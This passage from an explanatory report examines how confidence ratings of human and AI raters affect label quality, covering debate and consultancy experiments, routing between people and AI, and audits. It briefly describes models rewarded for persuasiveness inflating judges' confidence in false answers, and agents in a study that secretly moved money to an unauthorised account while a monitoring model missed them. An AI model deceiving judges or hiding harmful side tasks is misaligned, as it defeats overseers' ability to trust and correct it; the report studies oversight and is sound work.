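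Selecting labels by confidence can improve training when the confidence is sound. Afzali and colleagues had a small AI annotator label pairs of answers, then trained a larger model on only the 30% of labels about which the annotator was most confident. On harmlessness data, measured with a separate reward model, the larger model scored 72.3 when trained on those labels, 67.4 when trained on all of the annotator's labels and 66.2 when trained on human labels. On helpfulness data, the scores were 70.1, 66.8 and 66.4.

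Weighting labels by confidence helps when the confident labels are more accurate than the others they are weighted against. In the example of 2,000 invented labels, counting confident labels three times raises accuracy from 72% to 75% among raters without help and from 54% to 54.6% among raters with help, but lowers it when the two groups are combined. A developer who never mixes assisted and unassisted labels could gain from using raw confidence in this example, though not by much among the assisted labels.

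The developer can do better by using gold items to measure how accurate labels are at each level of confidence, then applying the formula of Afzali and colleagues, $2(p-0.5)$, to the measured accuracy instead of the stated confidence. If the dataset doesn't record who had help, confident labels get a weight of 0.18 and unsure ones 0.33, and accuracy rises from 63% to 64.1%. If the dataset does record it, the weights for confident and unsure labels are 0.8 and 0.4 without help, and 0.1 and 0 with help. Accuracy then rises to 70.8%, so most of the gain comes from recording who had help.

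The number of gold items limits how precise the correction can be. With 100 gold items in a group whose true accuracy is 55%, the estimate will typically be off by about five points. That is precise enough to show that a stated confidence of 90% corresponds to 55% accuracy, but not to distinguish 55% accuracy from 50%. Adding more gold items also can't restore distinctions that raters no longer make in their confidence ratings.

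Many projects already have something close to gold items. Before starting work, annotators for *HPSv3* had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies such items as a way to motivate annotators. To recalibrate raters' confidence, projects would need to mix these items into the ordinary work with the same assistant switched on, because an entrance test taken without AI help is weak evidence of how sure a rater will feel with it.

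Recalibration requires a trustworthy standard. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI raters to state probabilities that match how often annotators prefer each answer, using scores such as the Brier score as the reward. To get enough labels, the project used preferences from another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An AI rater trained this way could match Gemini's preferences perfectly and still share all of Gemini's mistakes. A developer can check the answers independently when the question is about facts or whether code works. For subjective tasks like tagging conversations, there may be no correct answer to check against, in which case the developer can't tell whether the confident labels should get extra weight.

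## The confidence of human judges in scalable oversight experiments

Developers need checked answers to recalibrate raters' confidence, but these are scarce in scalable oversight. The AI help itself therefore has to leave raters sure of right answers and doubtful of wrong ones. Researchers, who call the human rater a judge, have tested this mainly with two kinds of help, debate and consultancy.

### Debate and consultancy

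In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less about the subject than they do decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, assuming that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. If so, training models to win debates would also train them to be truthful. In a consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, and the judge can question it but hears from no opponent.

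Researchers use consultancy mostly as a baseline. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed it as a worst-case version of training on human feedback. In both, a person judges one model's answer and nobody points out its flaws. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant answers only half the questions correctly.

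The experiment used skilled human debaters as stand-ins for future models that argue well. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. The debaters and consultants could read the stories and show the judge short quotes, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between people and 74% of the 96 consultancies with a person. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, accuracy was 78% in debates and 80% in consultancies, too small a difference to show which was better.

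### The judge's probability as a reward

Judges can state a probability instead of picking a winner, and a developer can use that probability as the model's reward. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 proposal of this kind, called open consultancy. The model chooses which answer to defend and gives its reasons, and a person then states how likely that answer is to be correct.

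A consultant rewarded in this way gains 0.3 when the judge's confidence in its answer rises from 0.6 to 0.9, whether or not the answer is true. If the judge's accuracy is still 60%, the entire gain is a reward for inflating confidence. Some answers will inflate confidence more than others, perhaps because they cite sources for minor points or omit weak points. Training will favour those answers, since only differences between rewards affect what the model learns.

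A zero-sum debate works differently, because one side's gain is the other side's loss. Suppose each debater earns the judge's probability for its own answer. When the judge moves from 0.6 to 0.9, the favoured side gains 0.3 and the other side loses 0.3. Inflation therefore enlarges the reward for whichever side the judge already favours, and the effect on training depends on how often that side is right. If the judge favours the true answer in 60% of debates, the average reward for defending the truth is

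$$0.6\times 0.6+0.4\times 0.4=0.52$$

without inflation, and

$$0.6\times 0.9+0.4\times 0.1=0.58$$

with it. Uniform inflation actually strengthens the reward for honesty here! It also makes the reward noisier, because a dishonest debater who wins now earns 0.9 instead of 0.6.

Inflated confidence is more dangerous when it is uneven. If judges say 0.9 when they favour the false answer but only 0.6 when they favour the true one, the honest side's average falls to $0.6\times 0.6+0.4\times 0.1=0.40$. The dishonest side then scores higher on average, even though judges pick the truth 60% of the time. This would require judges to be more confident when wrong than when right within a single condition, a reversal like the one that let polished falsehoods win in the reward-model example.

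Rewards in a debate don't have to be zero-sum. Michael and colleagues ranked their human debaters by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's probability for their side. If that probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9 for one side, that side's score rises by about 0.6 and the other side's falls by 2, so the losing debater has a much stronger incentive to keep the judge unsure than the winning debater has to make the judge confident.

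*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a developer selects arguments for a judge's approval. The researchers had AI models write several versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. With consultants, stronger selection made an AI judge less accurate, because consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more persuasiveness than those arguing for right ones. In debates, more persuasive models made the judge more accurate. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment measured an AI judge's choices rather than a person's confidence, but it suggests that consultancy rewards persuasion regardless of truth in a way that debate does not.

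### Scoring the judge against the truth

A developer can also give judges a reason to report their doubts. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer. If a judge is right with probability $q$ and states confidence $p$, the expected score is

$$q\ln p+(1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

which is highest when $p=q$. At 60% accuracy, a judge who says 0.6 earns −0.67 on average, and one who says 0.9 earns −0.98. Saying 0.5 every time earns −0.69, so this judge would lose far less by professing total ignorance than by claiming to be 90% sure.

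Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, and subtracted 0.05 each time the judge prolonged the session. They ranked judges on a leaderboard but paid them by the hour. A judge who always said 50% would score −1 before the penalty. In consultancies with a human consultant, judges averaged −1.24. About 0.2 of that loss came from the penalty, so their score without it was roughly −1, even though they were right 74% of the time. If they had given their chosen answer a probability of 74% every time, they would have averaged about −0.83 before the penalty.

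Judges did better in debates between people, averaging roughly −0.75 before the penalty, but they would have scored −0.63 by saying "84%" every time. In both settings, judges lost more from poor calibration than they gained by varying their confidence from question to question, even though they saw the correct answer after every session.

The log score requires known answers. Michael and colleagues had them because their questions came from a published reading test, but they caution that judges may not get such feedback when they oversee real systems. Gold items, which have known answers, could provide that feedback. However, they tend to be questions that someone could check, and a judge who is well calibrated on those may be badly calibrated on harder ones.

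### How one-sided advice raises confidence

Among these experiments, a set published in October 2026 shows the clearest inflation of confidence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about little-known developments in science and technology, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Each person chose between a true and a false statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and answered again.

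| | People | Accuracy before and after | Confidence before and after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51%, 49% | 57, 73 | 16 people | 18 people |
| Debate | 92 | 41%, 58% | 58, 68 | 19 people | 4 people |

Judges' confidence rose by 16 points after consultancy, but their accuracy did not rise. After debate, confidence rose by ten points and accuracy by 16. The debate group's initial accuracy was unusually low, so some of its gain could have come from guessing again, which tends to move accuracy back towards 50%. But guessing again is unlikely, on its own, to produce 19 corrections and only four new mistakes.

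By the end, the consultancy judges were more confident than the debate judges but were right less often. The groups were small, so the nine-point gap in accuracy could be due to chance.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast on a subject people have strong opinions about. Half of the 68 judges accepted the scientific consensus on Covid-19 and half doubted it. They assessed claims such as "Pregnant women with coronavirus are at an increased risk of severe illness." GPT-4o argued over three rounds and could cite both reliable and unreliable websites. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

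Their Brier scores, on which lower is better, improved after debate and got worse after consultancy. The accuracy figures show how much of each change came from the answers and how much from the confidence ratings:

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Change due to accuracy | Change due to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% to 70.1% | 0.272 to 0.231 | −0.023 | −0.018 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% to 60.0% | 0.266 to 0.335 | +0.003 | +0.066 |

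More than half of the improvement under debate came from better answers, while nearly all the damage under consultancy came from changes in judges' confidence. A judge who entered 50% for every claim would score 0.25, so the ratings after consultancy were much less accurate than that baseline, and those after debate were slightly more accurate. Among judges who accepted the consensus and got a claim wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20 points under consultancy and by 10 under debate.

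The comparison is weaker because Rahman and colleagues did not assign judges to the two formats at random. They ran the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The starting scores are nearly equal, which is reassuring, but practised and careful judges may benefit more from any kind of help. Carro and colleagues used different people for each format and found the same contrast, so the selection of judges is less likely to explain it.

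The confidence scale causes problems in both studies. When there are only two answers, nobody should think their choice is less than 50% likely to be right. Yet Rahman and colleagues received enough ratings below 40 to analyse them as a separate group. Some judges evidently used the scale to express how sure they felt rather than a probability, which may account for part of the apparent miscalibration.

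### Are the confident judgments after a debate more often right?

Three of the experiments report how accuracy changes when the researchers keep only the confident judgments made after a debate.

| Experiment | All judgments correct | Confidence cut-off | Correct above the cut-off | Share of judgments kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, debates between people | 84% | 95% | 88% | Not reported |
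| Khan and colleagues, judges reading finished debates | About 88% | 75% | 94% | 65% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate and discussion groups | 61.3% | 85 out of 100 | 75.0% | 27.6% |

Confident judgments were more accurate than the rest in all three experiments, so none shows a reversal within debate. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the judgments below the confidence cut-off must have been right about 77% of the time. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the figure is about 56%, barely better than guessing, so their judges' confidence separated good judgments from poor ones fairly well.

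Carro and colleagues pooled judges from two formats to get this result. Judges in the two formats were right about equally often after the debate (58% and 63%), so the pooling probably didn't create the pattern. The result is good evidence against the idea that AI help generally makes confident judgments less accurate than unsure ones. It doesn't show that debate made confidence more informative, because the researchers didn't report the same analysis for judges' ratings from before the debate. They also didn't report it for consultancy, where confident judgments would be more likely to be the less accurate ones.

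The highest confidence ratings still tend to be too high. Michael and colleagues found that judges in every setting, including debates, were overconfident when they gave ratings between 90% and 100%. The judges' final answers were better calibrated after debates between people than after consultancies (expected calibration error of 0.11 versus 0.17), but judges who were at least 95% sure after such a debate were right only 88% of the time. Rahman and colleagues also found the worst overconfidence at ratings above 80%.

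Khan and colleagues' judges were underconfident in debates instead. One possible reason is that the interface didn't accept ratings above 95%. Another is that the researchers kept only 21 of their 30 judges after a trial phase, partly for the quality of their explanations, and these judges may have been more cautious than most people. The judges were better calibrated in debates than in consultancies, and their debate judgments were more accurate at every confidence cut-off.

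### When the AI is usually right

A real assistant is usually right more than half the time, and its users know it. Suppose a judge always accepts the AI's answer with 75% confidence. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the judge is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.19. If the AI argues for the wrong answer half of the time, as in a consultancy experiment, the judge's score worsens to 0.31. As with the film trivia, some of the harm may come from trust that would be sensible outside the experiment.

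Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which people knew the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In the larger one, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer and again after reading it. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability.

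People were more confident in the AI's answer after the research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did help them tell the two apart. The same thing happened among participants who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer.

This is a sign of biased reasoning, because good evidence should on average lower a person's confidence in a false answer. Let $A$ mean that the AI's answer is correct and $E$ be whatever the person finds. For someone who judges correctly how likely each finding would be if the answer were true or false, the average shift in log-odds towards a false answer is

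$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid \text{not }A)}\;\middle|\;\text{not }A\right]\le 0.$$

Recchia and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias made people surer whenever they found a web page that supported any of the AI's claims, even if the page didn't settle the question. This is plausible, but GPT-4 may also have made its mistakes on questions where the web is misleading, so even a careful searcher could end up surer of a wrong answer. Ten people who researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer were right 73% of the time, about the same as those who saw it, but that group is too small to settle the matter.

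Half of the 106 participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list did not make them more accurate overall. They moved towards the AI's wrong answers as much as the other participants did, but less towards its right answers. The list therefore made their confidence a slightly worse guide to whether the AI was right.

The smaller study suggests how much reward a model could get for wrong answers if a developer used such probabilities as rewards. In that study, 192 people each answered four questions while chatting with GPT-3.5. The probability they gave to the answer GPT-3.5 had produced beforehand rose from 53% to 81%. In log-odds, the average shift was 1.51 when that answer was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. These shifts would take a judge from 53% to about 84% for a right answer and 72% for a wrong one, so the wrong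 answer would get about 85% as much reward. The shift toward wrong answers might have been larger if GPT-3.5 had always argued for them, but in some conversations it argued for the correct answer instead.

Half of these 192 people first read arguments for both answers, a minimal form of debate. They moved less towards the AI's answer than the other half did, and were right more often on the questions it got wrong. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the people who read the arguments had worse final Brier scores (0.376 compared with 0.329). The AI was right on three questions out of four, so trusting it more was usually justified, and the arguments weakened people's confidence in its correct answers too.

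Whether a method that restrains people's confidence improves oversight depends on how often the AI is wrong and on whether the method creates more doubt about wrong answers than about right ones. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model as the consultant in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

### Discussion and voting among judges

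Carro and colleagues also had some judges discuss the question after reading a debate. In one format, two to four people talked in a chat room for up to ten minutes. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71, while accuracy went from 63% to 62%. In another, one person discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Confidence rose from 71 to 76 and accuracy from 54% to 57%, but the gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Discussion can inflate confidence even when only people take part, much as the eyewitnesses became surer after hearing that a partner had picked the same person.

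Combining the judges' separate answers worked better. The researchers took 216 people who had read a debate and afterwards sorted them into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. They then counted how many groups would have been right by a simple majority vote and how many by a vote weighted by each judge's confidence.

| | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
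|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 31 of 72 groups | 45 of 72 groups |
| Weighted by confidence | 33 of 72 groups | 47 of 72 groups |

Weighting votes by confidence did best, but only by two groups out of 72, which is weak evidence that it helps. It had the same small advantage before the debate, so there is no sign that reading the debate made people's confidence less useful for voting. A developer who wants both discussion and weighted votes should probably record each judge's confidence before the discussion starts.

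### Which protocols preserve the value of confidence

Judges' confidence was most reliable after debate. People who were surer after a debate were right more often in every experiment where this was measured, although the highest confidence ratings were usually too high. Consultancy with an AI that is wrong half the time raised confidence without improving accuracy. It is less clear whether confident judgments after such a consultancy are still better than hesitant ones, because the studies report much less about this. Online research after seeing the AI's answer falls in between, since it helped people tell right answers from wrong ones slightly but made them surer of both.

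Debate's advantage probably depends on evidence that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the false answer is true. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, the judge had not managed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent in a debate can supply that evidence, but in 46% of the debates where the judge chose wrongly, the honest debater had left out something important.

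Judges also need to hear the reply before they decide. In a quarter of the failed debates, the judge had stopped after a single round, when neither side had answered the other. In another 8%, the judge stopped immediately after switching sides. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in such cases, which would take little extra effort and help protect against confidence based on half of an argument.

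A judge's existing beliefs can matter more than the debate. Carro and colleagues first asked people about the general topic, for example whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Among the 92 people in the debate condition, those who started with a false general belief were right 44% of the time after the debate, compared with 70% for the others. Their average confidence was 70, compared with 66 for the others. This small difference in confidence is probably noise, since it went the other way among the 216 people in the voting analysis. A developer who looked only at confidence could not have told which group to trust, but asking about the general belief first would have helped.

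None of these experiments trained an AI on the confidence of human judges. Carro and colleagues' debaters, for instance, followed instructions to defend a fixed statement and could not learn what made these judges confident. If a developer used judges' probabilities as a reward, the model could find arguments that raise confidence in false answers more than in true ones, and debate would then reward lying. The developer would need to check gold items throughout training to see whether the judges' most confident decisions were still the most accurate.

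## Dividing rating work between people and AI by confidence

In a debate or consultancy, a person decides every question, including those the AI would answer better alone. Routing divides the work instead. For each item, a rule based on confidence decides whose label to keep. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes the most common version, in which an AI labels everything and people relabel the items it was least sure of. That rule ignores human confidence, but others depend on it:

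| Routing rule | Whose label the developer keeps | Does inflated human confidence change the routing? |
|---|---|---|
| AI's confidence alone | The AI's above a threshold, otherwise a person's | No |
| Person's confidence alone | The person's above a threshold, otherwise an expert's or the AI's | Yes |
| Comparison | That of whoever is more confident | Yes |

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sets out the ideal rule: give an item to a person exactly when that person is more likely than the AI to get it right. The rules in the table approximate this rule. For example, routing by the AI's confidence helps only if people are more accurate than the AI on the items where the AI is unsure.

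### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Jain and colleagues found a task where people do beat an unsure AI. Their AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, splits a sentence into factual claims, searches the web, picks out quotes, explains whether they support each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33 valid runs. The most common verdict became the AI's label, and the share of valid runs that gave it became the AI's confidence. If 20 of 33 valid runs ended in "accurate", the confidence would be 0.61.

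This confidence was fairly well calibrated. The researchers kept the AI's label when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the majority vote of several human raters.

| | All 1,918 sentences | 280 at or below 0.62 | Other 1,638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% | About 92% |
| Human majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% | About 82% |
| Routing | 89.3% | 71.3% (people) | About 92% (AI) |

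The last column follows from the other two. People corrected a net total of about 30 labels among the 280, which accounts for the whole 1.6-point gain. The researchers chose the threshold because it did well on these same sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

The table also implies that the AI made about 236 mistakes. About 125 of them, more than half, were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, so no person reviewed them. Sending all the high-confidence sentences to the same raters would have made the labels worse, because the raters were right on only about 82% of them. Catching the AI's confident mistakes therefore requires more accurate reviewers as well as more review.

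### Evidence helped, but verdicts misled

Jain and colleagues then tested whether AI help could make people more accurate on the 280 doubtful sentences. They assigned different raters to ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked alone, and the others saw various parts of the AI's output. These are the average accuracies of individual raters in three of the groups:

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
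|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is estimated from the other figures in its row.) Raters who saw everything over-relied on the AI, doing worse than unassisted raters on the sentences it got wrong. Raters who saw only search results and quotes did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. The AI can reach a wrong verdict by reasoning badly from sound quotes, so the quotes may still have been useful.

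Two other kinds of help had little effect. Search results without selected quotes left accuracy at 68.7%. Raters who saw a single-round debate about whether the sentence was accurate didn't over-rely on the AI, but they did no better when it was right. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%. This was a weak test of debate, because the debate was twice as long as any other form of help and nobody had trained the AI to argue both sides.

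The study's abstract lists confidence scores among the causes of over-reliance, but there is little evidence that the scores themselves cause it. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw a verdict and a confidence score did significantly worse than unassisted raters. Raters who saw only the verdict did not do significantly worse, but their estimated drop may have been almost as large. Among raters who saw the verdict and the AI's reasoning, those who also saw the score over-relied slightly less. Showing a verdict together with a written argument for it seems to have caused most of the over-reliance.

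The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% right, but those who saw the AI's verdicts and reasoning still over-relied on them.

### The benefit faded with practice

For the final combined accuracy, the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw search results and quotes. The majority vote of these raters was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised accuracy across all 1,918 sentences to 91.3%.

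This figure probably overstates the value of the evidence. The unassisted ratings behind the 89.3% came from the first experiment, and people from earlier experiments could take part again in later ones. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that some of the two-point gain may therefore come from practice.

A later round collected assisted and unassisted ratings at the same time, from raters who had become more experienced. The accuracy of unassisted individuals on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Routing with their majority vote reached 90.3%, compared with 90.5% when raters saw the evidence, so showing them the evidence added almost nothing. On the doubtful sentences, seeing the full output with its confidence score now lowered individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters can't assume that it will still help them months later.

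Raters also stated their confidence in each label, on a four-point scale from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", but the researchers did not use these ratings in their analysis. The study shows that AI verdicts can lead people into errors, but not whether the people who followed them also became more confident. It provides no evidence for or against any form of reversal in human confidence.

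### When the AI is sure and wrong

Rishub Jain also directed a broader follow-up, which found much less benefit. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers from 420 people to questions on science, facts, long texts and deceptive AI behaviour. On the 952 items used to test routing, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The researchers tried routing by the AI's confidence, by thresholds for both the AI and the humans, and by a mixture of threshold and comparison, with thresholds chosen on separate data. The best method got 69.3% right, about four more items than the AI alone, which could easily be chance.

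People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing couldn't have gained more than about nine points. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which items these were. On the deception tasks, the area under its ROC curve was about 0.50, which is no better than chance, and recalibration can't fix that.

One of those tasks used records of AI agents at work, and some of the agents secretly carried out a harmful side task. People and the AI tended to miss different cases, so good routing could have helped a lot. But GPT-5-mini was highly confident and wrong on about 40% of the records.

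Another part of the study shows how this can happen. The researchers had the AI break each item into smaller questions and pass the ones it was unsure of to a person. In one record, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The AI produced 14 questions about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks, but none about whether the agent was behaving suspiciously. It answered all 14 with high confidence, so it passed none to a person.

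Nalisnick and colleagues give a more general reason why routing is hard. Good routing depends on identifying where the person or the AI is better, and when the person uses information that the system can't observe, no amount of training data will fully show which is better.

Studies of routing between AI models often include a useful check: they compare routing by confidence with sending the same number of items at random. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026), an AI judge called Jev got 89.6% of one set of questions right. Sending roughly the tenth it was least confident about to a GPT model raised accuracy to 92.7%, compared with 90.2% for a random selection. But *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) found a clear advantage over random selection on only two of three datasets. A developer should run this comparison before paying people to review the items an AI was unsure of.

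Labels an AI is confident about need checking too. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found that labels with AI confidence of at least 0.9 were 97.5% accurate for figurative language but only 61.1% accurate for predicting toxicity in conversations. Agreement among several models may be a better signal than one model's confidence, as *TRAE* (2026) found for labelling company sustainability information. However, models can share a bias, as can raters who use the same assistant.

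### Showing people the AI's confidence

A developer could also show raters the AI's confidence and let them decide when to follow it. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) seems to support this. In the study, 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles, saw a scripted AI's advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then revise their answers. "Well-calibrated" confidence raised accuracy by 20 points, and "miscalibrated" confidence raised it by only 2.

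This result seems to conflict with the DeepMind study, where the AI's confidence was also fairly well calibrated but showing it didn't help. Part of the explanation is that the two studies define "calibrated" differently. Fregosi and colleagues call a confidence label calibrated when it is high on a right answer or low on a wrong one. By that standard, an AI that is right on 90% of its "90% sure" answers is miscalibrated on the other 10%. Their well-calibrated labels separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, which is closer to perfect resolution. A real AI could provide such labels only if it could identify which of its answers were wrong.

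The DeepMind raters were in almost the opposite position, because the AI's confidence on the 280 sentences was always between 0.5 and 0.62. Raters could tell from these scores that the AI was unsure, but they could hardly tell which of its verdicts to reject.

Following the AI was also more likely to improve accuracy in the puzzle study than in the DeepMind study. The scripted AI was right on half of the puzzles, while people in a pilot solved about 26%. In the DeepMind study, people were more accurate than the AI on the doubtful sentences. The puzzle solvers had also committed to an answer before seeing any advice, which may have made them less likely to accept the advice automatically.

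Fregosi and colleagues had no group that saw advice without confidence labels, so their experiment can't show that displaying confidence is better than hiding it. Everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the 18-point gap. The harm from misplaced confidence is clearer. People more readily gave up a right answer for wrong advice when that advice carried high confidence (0.46 on the study's measure) than when it carried low confidence (0.14).

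People usually don't notice when an AI is overconfident. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of those who worked with an overconfident AI noticed. People with the overconfident AI misused its advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for people with a well-calibrated AI.

Showing people an AI's confidence scores can distort their confidence as well as their answers. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's self-confidence drifted towards the confidence the AI displayed, and that this could persist after the AI was removed. For most people, this worsened their calibration. A developer who shows raters the AI's confidence and then routes items by the raters' confidence may therefore be using the AI's confidence twice.

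### Errors that never reach an expert

Human confidence is often a weak basis for routing even before an assistant inflates it. Xu and colleagues found an expected calibration error of 0.158 for the confidence behind majority answers. Recalibration cut that error to 0.038 but only improved the Brier score from 0.253 to 0.222, still close to the 0.25 for always entering 50%. AI may also have influenced the participants, since the instructions let them use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively.

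The recalibration method could also hide a reversal, in which the most confident judgments are the least accurate. Xu and colleagues used isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as stated confidence rises. If there were a reversal, the fitted curve would tend to be flat, and confidence would look uninformative to the developer when it was in fact misleading.

Inflation does more direct harm when a developer accepts raters' confident labels and sends only their unsure ones to experts. Here is an invented example with 1,000 labels, in which experts review every label below 80% confidence and always get it right:

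| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before review | 780 | 800 |
| Confident labels, which skip review | 600 (60 wrong) | 900 (160 wrong) |
| Unsure labels, which experts review | 400 (160 wrong) | 100 (40 wrong) |
| Correct after review | 940 | 840 |

AI help makes the raters slightly more accurate but the final dataset much less accurate. The raters' errors fall from 220 to 200, but the number that go unreviewed rises from 60 to 160. The developer might even count the change as a success, since the experts have a quarter as much work and find errors in the same share of the items they review.

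This failure can happen even though, with AI help, the confident labels are still right more often than the unsure ones (82% versus 60%). Raters' confidence only has to rise past the threshold on labels that are wrong.

A fixed quota is safer than a fixed threshold. If the developer always sends the 400 least confident labels to experts, inflated confidence doesn't change which labels they see, as long as the labels stay in the same order. But if the 900 confident labels all have a stated confidence of 90%, the experts review the 100 unsure labels and a random 300 of the others, and should catch about 93 errors. That leaves 893 correct labels, which is better than 840 but fewer than the 940 without AI help.

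Rules that keep the label from whichever of the two is more confident can fail in a similar way. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence, while a rater is right 70% of the time and reports 70%. The developer keeps the AI's labels and gets 80% accuracy. If the AI's explanations push the rater's confidence to 90% without improving their answers, the developer keeps the rater's labels and gets 70%.

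People who decide for themselves which tasks to give the AI can make the same mistake. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who were more confident in themselves were less likely to hand the next task to the AI. Training people to judge their own confidence better may not be enough to fix this. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people whose confidence the researchers had calibrated were more likely to follow whichever party was surer, themselves or the AI, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

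### Random audits

A developer can look for missed errors by sending a random sample of the *confident* labels to experts. In the invented example, auditing 10% of the 900 confident labels made with AI help takes 90 extra reviews and should find about 16 errors. Correcting them raises the final number of correct labels only from 840 to 856.

The audit is useful mainly because it lets the developer estimate the error rate in the other 810 labels. Before AI help, 10% of the confident labels were wrong. If the audit turns up 16 errors in 90 labels, the estimated rate is about 18%, give or take four points, and a rise that large would seldom be due to chance. The developer can then raise the confidence threshold, send more labels to experts or change the assistant.

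Random audits shouldn't replace targeted review as long as confidence helps predict which labels are right. In the example, experts find 40 errors per 100 low-confidence labels and about 18 per 100 high-confidence ones. But if confidence stops predicting accuracy, experts find just as many errors per hour by checking a random sample, which also shows how accurate the labels are overall.

The auditors need to work without seeing the original label or the assistant's output. Otherwise the explanation that convinced the rater may convince the auditor too, and the audit will miss errors. The same applies to audits of an AI's confident labels, but those reviewers must also be more accurate than the AI, which ordinary raters in the DeepMind study were not.

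Small audits can miss rare errors. If 2% of confident labels were wrong, a random sample of 90 would contain no errors about 16% of the time. If those errors were concentrated in one kind of item, such as deceptive behaviour by an AI agent, the developer would do better to audit a separate random sample of that kind than a few more labels of every kind.

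## Recording an eyewitness's confidence before feedback

An original label can't sway an auditor who hasn't seen it, and psychologists who study police lineups apply the same idea to the officer running the lineup. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect can't signal, by a word or a nod, that the witness has picked the suspect. The psychologists also want the officer to ask right away how sure the witness is, before anyone can comment on the choice.

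An early confidence statement gives the court a measurement from before any feedback, and there is good evidence that this measurement is useful. Making the statement might also leave the witness harder to influence later, but there is little evidence for this.

### The 1998 rules

*Recommendations for Lineups and Photospreads* (Wells, Small and colleagues, 1998) proposed four rules. First, the person who runs the lineup should not know who the suspect is. Second, witnesses should be told this, and also that the culprit may be absent. Third, the suspect should not stand out. Fourth, witnesses should say how confident they are when they make the identification, before they get any feedback. The American Psychology-Law Society adopted the article as an official review paper.

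At the time, the detective on the case usually ran the lineup. The article describes a robbery case in which a detective meant to show the witness a photo of his suspect, James Washington, but had mistakenly been sent a photo of someone else. The witness picked that photo anyway. One of the psychologists later gave 50 people a picture of Washington and asked who in the lineup looked most like him, and none of them chose the man the witness had picked. The article concludes that the only plausible explanation is that the detective steered the witness. That conclusion is too strong, because a witness who guessed would have had a one in six chance of picking that photo.

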